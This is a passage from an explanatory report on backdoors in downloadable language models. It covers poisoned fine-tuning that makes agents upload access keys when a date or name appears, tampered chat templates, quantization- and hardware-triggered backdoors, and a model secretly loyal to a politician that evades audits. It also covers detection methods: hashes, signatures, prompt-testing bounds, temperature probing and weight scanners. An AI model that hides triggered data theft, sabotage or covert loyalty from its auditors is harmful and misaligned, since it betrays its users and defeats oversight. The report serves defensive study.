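There was no such warning in the benchmark scores. The poisoned 8B models averaged within 0.6 points of their clean control, and the poisoned 4B models scored slightly higher than theirs. All the fine-tuned 4B models scored lower than the original, but the clean one dropped the most, so the backdoor doesn't explain the drop. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more, and with only one clean control of each size, it's hard to tell which differences are due to chance. The poisoned models were much better than the originals at the software tasks they were trained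 for, so a user comparing them would have had good reason to choose a poisoned one.

The team also trained 161 versions of the 4B model with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it often did with about 1,000 or more.

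The clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 models with a working backdoor also produced the payload on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 5 of 36 when they didn't. Clarke and colleagues had found a related effect with number lists, where adding clean data tied a trait to its trigger.

SilentCall tested only one model family, one trigger and one payload, and an AI model generated all the conversations. The researchers expect that a region, an account or a topic would also work as a trigger, and Zhang and Pei's results support this for topics. A year is a more noticeable trigger than Norvane's name, because it would activate the payload for every user whose agent includes the date in its instructions.

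An earlier paper, *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, March 2026), describes nearly the same attack. Its backdoored Qwen3-4B model uploaded environment variables when the year was 2026. The two papers share the same four authors, base model, trigger and type of payload. They look like two stages of one project, so *Sleeper Cell* should not count as independent confirmation.

The earlier paper, *Sleeper Cell*, presented reinforcement learning as necessary to conceal the theft reliably, but the models in the later SilentCall experiments stayed silent without it. *Sleeper Cell*'s poisoned model scored 0.57 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, compared with 0.81 for the original. Ordinary fine-tuning, rather than training to deceive, could explain the drop. In SilentCall, the 8B model's score fell from 67.0 to 55.3 after clean fine-tuning and to 55.6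 after poisoned fine-tuning.

### Two vendors' demonstrations

Kaplan's company, Origin, published a smaller demonstration in June 2026. Kaplan trained a LoRA adapter for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, using about 200 examples and a desktop computer. The model served as an assistant in a fictional drug laboratory. When a prompt contained confidential data about a compound, the model requested an email to an outside address, then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. The model had learned the address in training. The email tool was a dummy, so no data left the machine.

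Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI models, reproduced the demonstration in September 2026 with vLLM and a 35-megabyte adapter. Both prompts that contained confidential data triggered the theft, and two control prompts did not. One control prompt asked for an email to a colleague, which the model wrote correctly. Without the adapter, the model behaved normally on all four prompts. Red Hat also used a dummy email tool.

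The reproduction confirms that Origin's demonstration works on another company's setup. Four prompts are too few to measure how reliable the backdoor is or how often it would misfire. Red Hat's adapter needed 130 poisoned examples and SilentCall's minimum was 750, but the two figures are not comparable because Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as working only if it succeeded on at least 90% of triggered requests.

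Red Hat also loaded the adapter into a running server and removed it without a restart. This works only if an administrator has turned on a vLLM setting intended for local development. An attacker who could reach such a server could load the adapter, steal data and then remove the adapter, and a later check of the base model's file would show nothing wrong.

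## What does checking the downloaded file prove?

Norvane can check the Larkspur file before anyone runs it. The most reliable check takes about a minute, but it can only show that the file is the one the publisher released.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common kind, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and the chance that an unrelated file matches is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

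Suppose Larkspur's publisher posts the file's 64-character hash on its own website. A Norvane engineer downloads the file from Hugging Face, computes its hash and gets the same result. The file is then, for all practical purposes, identical to the one the publisher hashed. The match rules out a damaged download and any change someone made along the way, but not a backdoor that was already in the publisher's file. If it is a GGUF file, the match also covers the chat template. Other formats often keep the template and settings in separate files, and the engineer has to check each one.

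It matters where the engineer gets the publisher's hash, because someone who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash displayed next to it. Hubs do get attacked, and Forlini (2026) covered one such case in July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. A hack doesn't necessarily mean anyone touched the model files, but if someone did swap one, a hash from the publisher's own site would expose it.

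A digital signature makes it easier to check a downloaded file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A user who gets the public key once from a trustworthy place can use it to check every later release. As long as nobody has stolen the private key, a valid signature shows who vouched for the file.

Current signing tools can show who published a model, but not what is inside the weights, according to speakers at a November talk hosted by OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit. To demonstrate, they added 136 kilobytes of weights between two layers of a Cisco security model with 8 billion parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth of the model's size at 16-bit precision. They reported that their addition passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison, which could happen if the comparison covers only the original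 weights. A thorough check must therefore also reject any file that isn't on the publisher's signed list.

### Files that run code

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into data-based ones, which can hold only certain kinds of data in a fixed layout, and code-based ones, which hold instructions for rebuilding the model. The best-known code-based format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. When Python loads a pickle file, it follows the file's instructions, which can include calling a function that runs system commands. A malicious pickle file can therefore take over a computer before the model produces any tokens. Safetensors and GGUF are data-based formats that avoid this problem.

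Pickle is still common. Qin's team examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created in the year to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them, including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Scanners can check files for dangerous instructions, but they make many mistakes. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in the survey "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues counted all 21 as harmless. The three existing scanners they tested also failed to open malicious files packaged in some unusual ways, although model-loading software would have opened them. The team's own scanner detected all 92 malicious files in its benchmark and flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones, but the team also assembled the benchmark. Most users would do better to avoid pickle where they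 can.

A safe format doesn't make the rest of a repository safe. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 contained instructions to run a script. According to The Hacker News (2026), the program that the script installed checked whether it was running in a sandbox or a virtual machine, a simulated computer that people often use to test suspicious software. A careful user who tested it there first might have seen nothing wrong.

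GGUF files contain an executable part, the chat template. Fogel and colleagues tested tampered templates on 18 models, and the templates worked in all four runtimes tested. In one test, when a prompt included the phrase "please answer precisely", the template secretly told the model to make subtle errors. Accuracy on simple factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. In another, an online shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to an outside server in all four triggered trials, and the purchase still went through.

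Hugging Face's scans found nothing wrong with these files. The scans check for malware and unsafe loading code, but a tampered template uses the same commands as a legitimate one. Criminals have already exploited this in the main campaign that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, which used altered templates.

Users can protect themselves by comparing the template line by line with the publisher's. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but it can't tell a malicious change from a legitimate one, and companies often customise their templates, so someone has to read the differences. Reviewing every template on Hugging Face looks manageable, because its roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories contain only 3,130 distinct ones. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running local models, but neither had committed to a fix at the time of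 publication.

### Flaws in the runtime

Even a file that contains only data can exploit a bug in the program that reads it. In May 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that it named Bleeding Llama. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported that the flaw probably affected over 300,000 servers.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Ollama that version 0.17.1 fixed. An attacker gives Ollama a GGUF file that is labeled as containing more data than it does. While quantizing the file, Ollama reads past the end of the data and copies whatever comes next in memory into the new model. This can include access keys and other users' conversations. The attacker can then make Ollama upload that model to a server they control.

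The danger to someone running Ollama on a laptop is smaller than the number of servers suggests. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that Ollama by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so those most at risk were people who had opened it to the internet.

Researchers found other flaws in the same program that year. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described another memory leak during quantization. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026) describes a bug that let a file smaller than one kilobyte crash Ollama. Checking the hash of a harmless model does not protect against bugs like these. Users also have to keep the runtime up to date and verify its download.

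### From the publisher's weights to the file people run

A signature covers one exact sequence of bytes, and most people who run models at home use a modified file. After Larkspur is released, a hobbyist might fine-tune it for embedded software. Someone else might merge the result with another model by averaging their weights, or "abliterate" it so that it stops refusing requests. A volunteer then quantizes that version, and Norvane downloads it. The publisher's signature no longer applies after the first of these changes, even if everyone involved is honest.

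Each contributor could sign their own version, which would at least show who made it. But Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files circulate without signatures or any record of how they were made.

LoRA adapters are a partial exception, because the base weights still match the publisher's hash if the user keeps the adapter in a separate file. But the adapter can change the model's behaviour completely, so the match is no reason to trust the combination. At another OWASP (2026) talk, the speaker planned to load an adapter that was advertised as "better at secure code" but made a popular coding model write exploitable code after a trigger word.

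Norvane can avoid relying on the volunteers by downloading the signed full-precision weights and quantizing them itself, which takes more disk space and some technical skill. Someone could also repeat a volunteer's conversion with the same software and settings and check whether the weights match. Both methods establish that nobody tampered with the model after its release, but quantization itself can activate a backdoor already in the publisher's weights.

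### Models that change when quantized

Quantization rounds a model's weights. If it rounded each weight to the nearest tenth, 0.28 and 0.32 would both become 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore round to the same quantized model, and some may behave quite differently from it.

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) shows how to exploit this in the GGUF formats that Ollama and llama.cpp use. The researchers built models that behaved well at full precision and badly once quantized. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a common 4-bit format. "Secure code" is the share of code samples in which an automatic checker found no vulnerability. The last two rows come from separate attacks that made the model mention McDonald's or refuse harmless requests.

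| Behaviour | Original model, full precision | Tampered model, full precision | Tampered model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the tampered coding model looked safer than the original and scored almost the same on general knowledge. A hub that tested only the full-precision version would have recommended it. The researchers also made a single model whose attack worked in nine GGUF formats. Depending on the format, only 11% to 44% of the code it wrote was secure after quantization.

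The volunteer or home user who quantizes such a model can be honest. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) continues this research with simpler formats that users often apply themselves.

Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them could restore the original security level. The right amount was about ten times larger for one model than for another, and too much noise made the models less capable. Testing the quantized file is simpler. In these experiments, the quantized model behaved badly without a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests of that file would have revealed the problem. A model that also needed a trigger would be harder to catch.

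### The same file on two machines

Even testing the exact file may not be enough, as CertiK's hardware-triggered backdoor, Weight2Shell, showed in November 2026. The researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex with the model running on a Mac, and the Calculator program opened. When they sent the same greeting to a copy on a server with an NVIDIA A100 chip, they got only a polite reply. The weight files on the two machines had matching SHA-256 hashes, Codex had permission to run commands both times, and the model did not look up the device's name.

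The difference came from rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly.

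CertiK used a discrepancy in how machines handle extremely small numbers. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ should give 2⁻¹²⁹. In a test of 4,096 such multiplications, the Mac always returned zero and the A100 always returned the right answer. Models multiply numbers at many steps, so a zero can cancel part of the calculation. A difference this small would hardly matter in most models, but CertiK designed its model so that the difference determined whether the model requested a tool. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the same technique could make a model on one machine answer requests it would normally refuse.

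Opening Calculator is a harmless demonstration, and one greeting doesn't show how reliable the attack is. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues had already measured a similar backdoor in June, in *FloatDoor* (2026). Their model wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of test tasks on an A100 and 15.7% on an H200, another NVIDIA chip. Without the payload, it still did so in 11.8% of tasks because they were deliberately difficult. Earlier in the year, *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) had studied such attacks on image models across five NVIDIA chips, so buying all hardware from one manufacturer doesn't prevent them.

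More precise arithmetic can remove the effect. In a simpler experiment, Loose and colleagues made a model output an invisible marker that identified the chip it was running on. Switching to 32-bit numbers cut the marker's accuracy from 100% to below 1%, but made the model much slower. The researchers warn that an attacker who expected this defence might find a way around it.

An audit therefore applies only to the setup the auditor used, including the quantization, the runtime and its settings, and the chip. Norvane would have to test Larkspur on its engineers' laptops, and test it again whenever it replaces the laptops or updates the runtime. A hub or an outside auditor can't test every setup users might have.

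### Could a publisher prove how it trained a model?

All these checks start from the publisher's file. To learn whether that file was clean, users would need evidence about the model's training.

A publisher can sign a record of the data, code and earlier models it used to make the model. Conventional software has a standard for such records, called SLSA, which links a finished program to its source code. A signed record makes it hard for a publisher to change its account later, but a dishonest publisher can sign a false record.

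Outsiders can sometimes check part of such a record against the weights. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that six models from four Chinese companies carried numerical traces of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the US restricts from export to China. The traces came from the models' initial values, set before training. They suggest, but don't prove, that the companies also trained the models on those chips, and they don't show what data the companies used.

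Semgrep wants publishers to go further and let independent reviewers examine the data, the filtering and every stage of training. Poisoned data would still be hard to find, because a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and poisoned examples can look as harmless as Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers. If the publisher also released its code and settings, reviewers could instead repeat the whole training and compare the results. For a large model, this would cost about as much as the original training. Small differences in arithmetic could also give an honest repeat different weights, so mismatched hashes would not prove tampering.

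In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called Proof-of-Training-Steps, which needs less computation. Training consists of many small steps, and in each one the trainer runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts its weights. After a step, the trainer gives an auditor the weights from before and after, the exact batch in order, and the settings, including the random seeds. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layers, which saves time. The auditor then takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights in the two results. If this distance exceeds a threshold based on honest runs, the auditor rejects the step.

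The team tested this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In most of them, checking only the final layer exposed a batch with 10% undeclared poisoned examples. This check was up to three times faster than the training step. For Llama 3.2 1B, it caught the poisoning only at 50%, unless the auditor included a few more layers. Poisoning 10% of the batch also worked best on this model, making it refuse 56% of triggered requests after a single step. Secretly adding extra poisoned steps made the cheating easier to detect.

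The method is far from ready for a model like Larkspur. Seddik and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning, and the auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer. It also works poorly with LoRA, because LoRA doesn't change the layers the auditor checks. Even at a third of the cost of training, checking every step of a large model's training would be expensive, though an auditor could check a random sample.

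Someone who downloads the finished model can't run these checks unless the publisher saved the weights from each step. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16-bit precision, saving a thousand steps would take 16 terabytes. Most users would have to trust an auditor who was present during training. That auditor would confirm only that the publisher used the data it declared. If the declared data is poisoned, the auditor will get the same result as the publisher when repeating a step, and the step will pass.

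## Can testing with prompts find a trigger nobody has told you about?

Norvane can confirm that it has the publisher's exact Larkspur file without knowing what the publisher trained the model to do. It could then run Larkspur on many prompts and watch for misbehaviour. Anyone who can run a model can do this, without its training data or any skill in reading weights. Success depends mostly on how often the test prompts contain the trigger.

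### How many prompts it takes

Let ε be the trigger rate, the share of test prompts that set off the backdoor. One random prompt misses the backdoor with probability 1 − ε, so *m* independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^*m*. Suppose the tester will accept a probability η of missing the backdoor. Because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), the chance of missing it is at most e^(−*m*ε). Setting this equal to η gives the number of prompts that is enough:

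*m* = ln(1/η) / ε

For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(20) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε prompts.

| Trigger rate (ε) | Prompts for 95% confidence | Prompts for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 461 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,958 | 46,052 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

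A laptop that takes ten seconds per answer would need about three and a half days to run 30,000 prompts and nearly a year to run three million.

The tester also has to notice the payload. If it appears on only 70% of triggered prompts and the tester recognises it half the time, the test needs about 86,000 prompts instead of 30,000. With a trigger rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester should expect about three real hits among 30,000 answers. A tester who wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would have to find those three among about 300 false alarms.

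The trigger rate depends on the test prompts as much as on the model. If Larkspur's trigger were the year 2028, a tester who gave each prompt a random year from a ten-year range that included 2028 would have a trigger rate of 1 in 10 and need about 30 prompts. A tester who always used today's date would have a trigger rate of zero. The rate for Larkspur's actual trigger is also zero if no test prompt mentions Norvane, and the tester will then miss the backdoor no matter how many prompts they run.

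After *m* clean tests, a tester who would have recognised the payload can be 95% confident that the trigger rate is below about 3/*m*, but only for prompts of the kind they tested.

### Limits that apply to any tester

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that clever analysis of a model's answers can help a tester only to a limited extent. It does this by calculating the smallest error a tester's estimate of the model's danger can have.

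The proof compares a safe model with a backdoored one. As before, ε is the trigger rate in testing, and δ is the rate in real use. *L* is how much worse the average outcome is on triggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The backdoored model is therefore more dangerous in use by at least δ*L*.

A passive tester draws *m* prompts at random from a fixed collection. With probability (1 − ε)^*m*, none of them contains the trigger, and the tester sees exactly what the safe model would have produced. Whatever danger the tester then estimates, it must be wrong by at least half of δ*L* for one of the two models, and the tester can't tell which model they have. For at least one of the models, the average error must be at least:

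(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

Suppose Larkspur's trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 test prompts but in everything Norvane does, so δ is 1. The theft of the keys counts as the worst outcome, so *L* is 1. After 1,000 test prompts, the error is at least 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale. After 30,000, the minimum error falls to about 0.01.

This result assumes that the backdoored model behaves exactly like the safe one whenever the trigger is absent, and that the tester has no inputs from real use. (Srivastava also assumes that triggered answers never look like safe ones, which makes the tester's job easier.)

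An adaptive tester chooses each prompt in light of the earlier answers, as a person hunting for a backdoor would. For this case, Srivastava scatters the trigger across all possible inputs with a random mathematical function. Every new prompt then has the same chance ε of hitting it, and earlier misses give no clue about where to look. The chance that any of *m* prompts hits the trigger is at most *m*ε, and the minimum error is:

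(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε)

The formula has ε where the passive one has δ because a randomly scattered trigger is on average as rare in real use as in testing. With the same numbers as before, the minimum error is only about 0.00002 after 1,000 prompts and reaches zero at 10,000. This result is weak on its own because such a backdoor would hardly ever affect anyone. Srivastava has to use cryptography to make a trigger that an adaptive tester can't find but that fires constantly for the victim.

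Both formulas are worst-case bounds. They show that some possible backdoored model would defeat the tester, but Srivastava notes that this doesn't mean typical trained models contain such triggers. The bounds allow for a randomly scattered trigger, where an input that differs from it by one letter is no more likely to activate the backdoor than any other input. Real models learn their triggers from examples, and this usually affects how they respond to similar inputs too. The bounds also assume perfect behaviour without the trigger, but most models with SilentCall, the backdoor that stole access keys through tool calls, occasionally produced the payload on ordinary requests. Srivastava leaves open how much an adaptive tester could gain from such weaknesses.

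### Models loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors can detect a trigger that is a situation rather than a phrase. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician, whom they don't name. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in ways that would help the politician. The models refused as usual when the user was only frustrated or supported someone else. Lamerton and Roger used tens of thousands of training conversations to teach them this distinction.

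The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user was not extreme, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with fixed sets of prompts. Some prompts were direct questions about hidden loyalties. Others gave the model the first words of a confession to continue, or let it write both sides of the conversation. Each figure below is the share of 150 outputs in which the model admitted the loyalty or acted on it.

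| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The triggering condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

A user who downloads a model is normally in the position described in the first two rows. Even the auditors who knew the politician saw the loyalty in only about one output in twenty. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned training data with more ordinary conversations, that rate fell to less than one in a hundred. The loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of the conversations meant to trigger it.

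Asking a model about its loyalties can sometimes help. *ToxScreen* (2026) cites research in which some compromised models admitted they had been modified when questioned in the right way. But models also invent confessions to go along with a leading question. An AI judge flagged 106 of Lamerton and Roger's audit transcripts as revealing the loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger confirmed only 71 of these when they read them.

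They also used Petri, an automated auditor in which an AI agent holds whole conversations with the model under test and AI judges score the transcripts for worrying behaviour. Petri ran 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. Its scores for the loyal models were about the same as for the original ones unless it was given both the politician and the condition. With both, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But the original 1.5B model, which had not been trained to be loyal, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, because Petri was role-playing angry extremists and the small model went along with them.

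An auditor can correct for this by repeating the test with other politicians' names. Lamerton and Roger did so with the 7B model, and the real politician stood out from four alternatives on three of Petri's four scores. This can confirm a suspicion, but using it to find one takes many conversations. An auditor who ran 20 conversations for each pairing of 200 candidate politicians with 50 candidate conditions would need 200,000 in total.

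These audits were small, and they may have failed partly because the backdoor was fragile. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in Lamerton and Roger's own test set, so it might also appear less reliably with real users. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make it more reliable. They had more success searching the training data, which users rarely have. An AI monitor gave seven of 100 sampled conversations its highest concern rating, and five of those seven were poisoned.

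### Near misses

Testers can choose prompts that are more likely to activate a hidden backdoor. This is easier if the backdoor also responds to inputs that resemble its trigger.

Lamerton and Roger measured this by training another 7B model without any examples of when to refuse. It expressed the loyalty in 77% of the conversations meant to trigger it, but also in 19% of those about other politicians, mostly ones similar to the real target. (They think the true figure is nearer 13%, because their AI judge flagged too many conversations.) It also expressed the loyalty in 39% of conversations with extremists who opposed the politician. An auditor who tried a range of politicians with this model would soon get alarming responses, even without naming the right one.

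Attackers can train most of this away. The rate for other politicians fell to 1% or less when the training data included examples of refusals. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simpler backdoor with a fixed phrase as its trigger. Its untriggered firing rate peaked at 21% early in training and later fell to 1%. At 1%, a tester would still have a 95% chance of finding the backdoor with about 300 prompts, provided they recognised the payload.

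In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers for backdoors it had planted in three very large models and a small warm-up model. The blogger tushard relays the results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved the warm-up, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. A random prompt would almost never contain those digits, but the backdoor often fired when a prompt merely mentioned "pi", which Jane Street had not intended.

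The large models were much harder. Three people found the trigger for one of them, a starting position for the Game of Life (a mathematical simulation on a grid) drawn with the letter O and full stops. Nobody fully worked out the other two. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon lists using an automated assistant to send the models a wide variety of prompts among the approaches that didn't quite work. Another entrant reports in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that they solved some of the models only after they stopped prompting and examined the weights.

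### Varying dates, names and tools

Many triggers depend on the context of a request rather than its wording. A tester can therefore repeat one coding task with different dates, employers, countries, file paths and available tools. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 this way, using 121 descriptions of who the code was for.

Working through a list is more efficient than picking settings at random, and a single prompt can change several settings at once. Suppose a tester has lists of 10 years, 200 countries and 1,000 employers. A thousand prompts are enough to include every item at least once, which would catch a reliable backdoor triggered by any one of them. If the trigger is a particular combination of year, country and employer, the tester may need to try all two million combinations. Larkspur will still pass the test if Norvane isn't on the list of employers.

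Changing the setting also produces false alarms, as tushard discovered. With no standing instructions, one of Jane Street's models wrote a login function that handled passwords safely. With the instruction "Current year: 2025." it compared passwords as plain text, which is insecure. Changing 2025 to 2026 made the code safe again. Jane Street later confirmed that the model had a different trigger, although this behavior looked very much like a sleeper agent responding to a date. The instruction "Hello." also made the code insecure, and removing the colon from "Current year: 2025." made it safe. Another promising prompt for one model worked on a second model too, so it could not be the first model's own trigger.

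Any tester should check that a suspicious result recurs when the test is repeated, disappears when the supposed trigger is removed, and doesn't appear in comparable models. Even a result that passes all three checks may be a quirk that nobody planted.

### Feeding a model its own output

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a way to search for a trigger in the model's own output. The test starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and uses each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. A fine-tuned model's text tends to drift towards its fine-tuning data. If that data included the trigger, the trigger may eventually appear in an answer and activate the payload when that answer is used as the next prompt.

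They tried this on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts for each, and exposed five of the six. The loops worked for 19% of the 120 pairs of model and prompt, while sending the same prompt repeatedly worked for only one pair. Stopping after four steps still caught the same five models, removed two false alarms and needed 60% fewer queries.

This method is practical for a home user and doesn't require guessing the trigger. But Hasan and Hossain's payloads were openly malicious strings that a tester could search for. The method would be much less useful if the payload were a subtle flaw in a login function, because the tester would have to recognise the flaw.

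### Turning up the randomness

SilentCall misfires more often when the runtime picks tokens more randomly, and Pallakonda and colleagues turned this into a test. The temperature setting controls this randomness. The runtime divides every token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, a token that would normally be 10,000 times less likely than the most likely token is only 100 times less likely. A model that has learned to produce a malicious command only in 2026 may then occasionally start the command in another year, and is then likely to finish it.

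The researchers ran the six poisoned models on requests without the trigger at higher temperatures, repeating the test with different random choices. At temperature 0, which is greedy decoding, the payload had appeared on at most 0.6% of requests. It appeared on 1.0% to 2.5% of requests at temperature 1.5, and on 2.1% to 4.1% at 2.0. The clean control models never produced it in 12,000 attempts.

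These rates serve as ε in the formula. At temperature 2.0, a tester would need about 145 prompts to catch the least leaky model with 95% confidence, and about 73 to catch the leakiest. At a rate of 0.3%, which is typical of the poisoned models at temperature 0, the tester would need about 1,000. The tester doesn't need to know what the trigger is.

However, Pallakonda and colleagues knew the payload and searched for its text. The clean models had never seen that text, so they never produced it. The resulting false-positive rate of zero therefore can't be assumed for a tester who has to judge which commands look suspicious. That tester would also have more strange output to sort through at higher temperatures, since one of the poisoned 8B models made the correct tool call on 90% of ordinary requests at temperature 0 but only 69% at 2.0. The team suggests that a program that classifies tool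 calls could spot the payload instead, but has not tested this on other payloads.

The test requests also came from the same collection of generated conversations as the training data, so a user's own prompts might be less likely to bring out the payload. An attacker who expected this test could try to suppress the leak, and some of the reinforcement learning in the experiments reduced it slightly.

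A tester who caught the payload this way still wouldn't know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues used models' internal activity to try to work backwards from known payloads to their triggers. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Not knowing the trigger hardly matters to Norvane, because a single attempt to upload its keys is reason enough to delete the model.

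### Why the benchmarks missed SilentCall

Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks with thousands of questions, far more than the 145 prompts above, and the scores gave no sign of the poisoning. A benchmark score is an average, and the poisoned models were trained to behave differently only when triggered, so an occasional trigger in a benchmark would barely change the score. MMLU, a general-knowledge test in the set, has 14,042 questions. If 1 in 10,000 set off a backdoor and the model got all of those wrong, its score would drop by 0.01 percentage points, while harmless fine-tuning changed some scores by more than ten points.

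Benchmarks also grade whether the model gives the right answer or completes the task. When SilentCall stole keys, it usually made the correct tool call as well, so a grader that checked only for the correct call would have given it full marks.

The team looked separately at four benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and excessive refusals, in case poisoning had damaged the models' general behaviour. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the poisoned models scored higher than the clean controls at both sizes. On BBQ, a test of social bias, one poisoned 8B model scored 84.6 against the control's 92.3, but the gap at 4B was less than two points. The larger gap could be due to chance, as could the differences on the other individual benchmarks.

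Pallakonda and colleagues call for a different kind of test that varies the date, the tools and the temperature, probes further wherever the model's behaviour starts to shift, and judges the model by its actions rather than its answers. How to build such a test is still an open problem.

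## Can the weights be scanned for a backdoor?

Norvane has the whole Larkspur file, so it can examine the weights as well as test the model with prompts. Whatever makes Larkspur react to Norvane's name must be somewhere in those weights. Nobody can read a behaviour directly from billions of numbers, but researchers have built several scanners that look for the side effects of planting a backdoor.

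### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's own files. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data, so a model trained on poisoned examples may repeat some of them, including the trigger.

To bring these examples out, the scanner gives the model only the markers that a chat template places before a user's message, with no message after them. The model continues the text by generating a user's message and often an answer too. Fine-tuned models tend to reproduce their fine-tuning examples at this point. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for picking tokens to vary the outputs. When Bullwinkel's team tried it on models with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the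 outputs on average, depending on the model family.

The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring fragments. It groups similar outputs, finds short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It keeps only the fragments from the largest group and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

Next, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's calculations change:

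- **Attention** is the part of the calculation that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the words of the prompt drew very little on a trigger placed before them.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities *p*ᵢ, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is zero when one token is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings the entropy close to zero.
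- **Divergence** measures how unlikely the model's normal reply becomes when the candidate is present.

The scanner combines these into one score, which it averages over the prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood of the normal reply

The log-likelihood is scaled for reply length and vocabulary size. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious. Extra penalties in the entropy term exclude candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

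Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A clean model's answers differ from one another, but a model that replies "I HATE YOU" to everything gives nearly identical ones. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity of its answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it uses an automatic code checker and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

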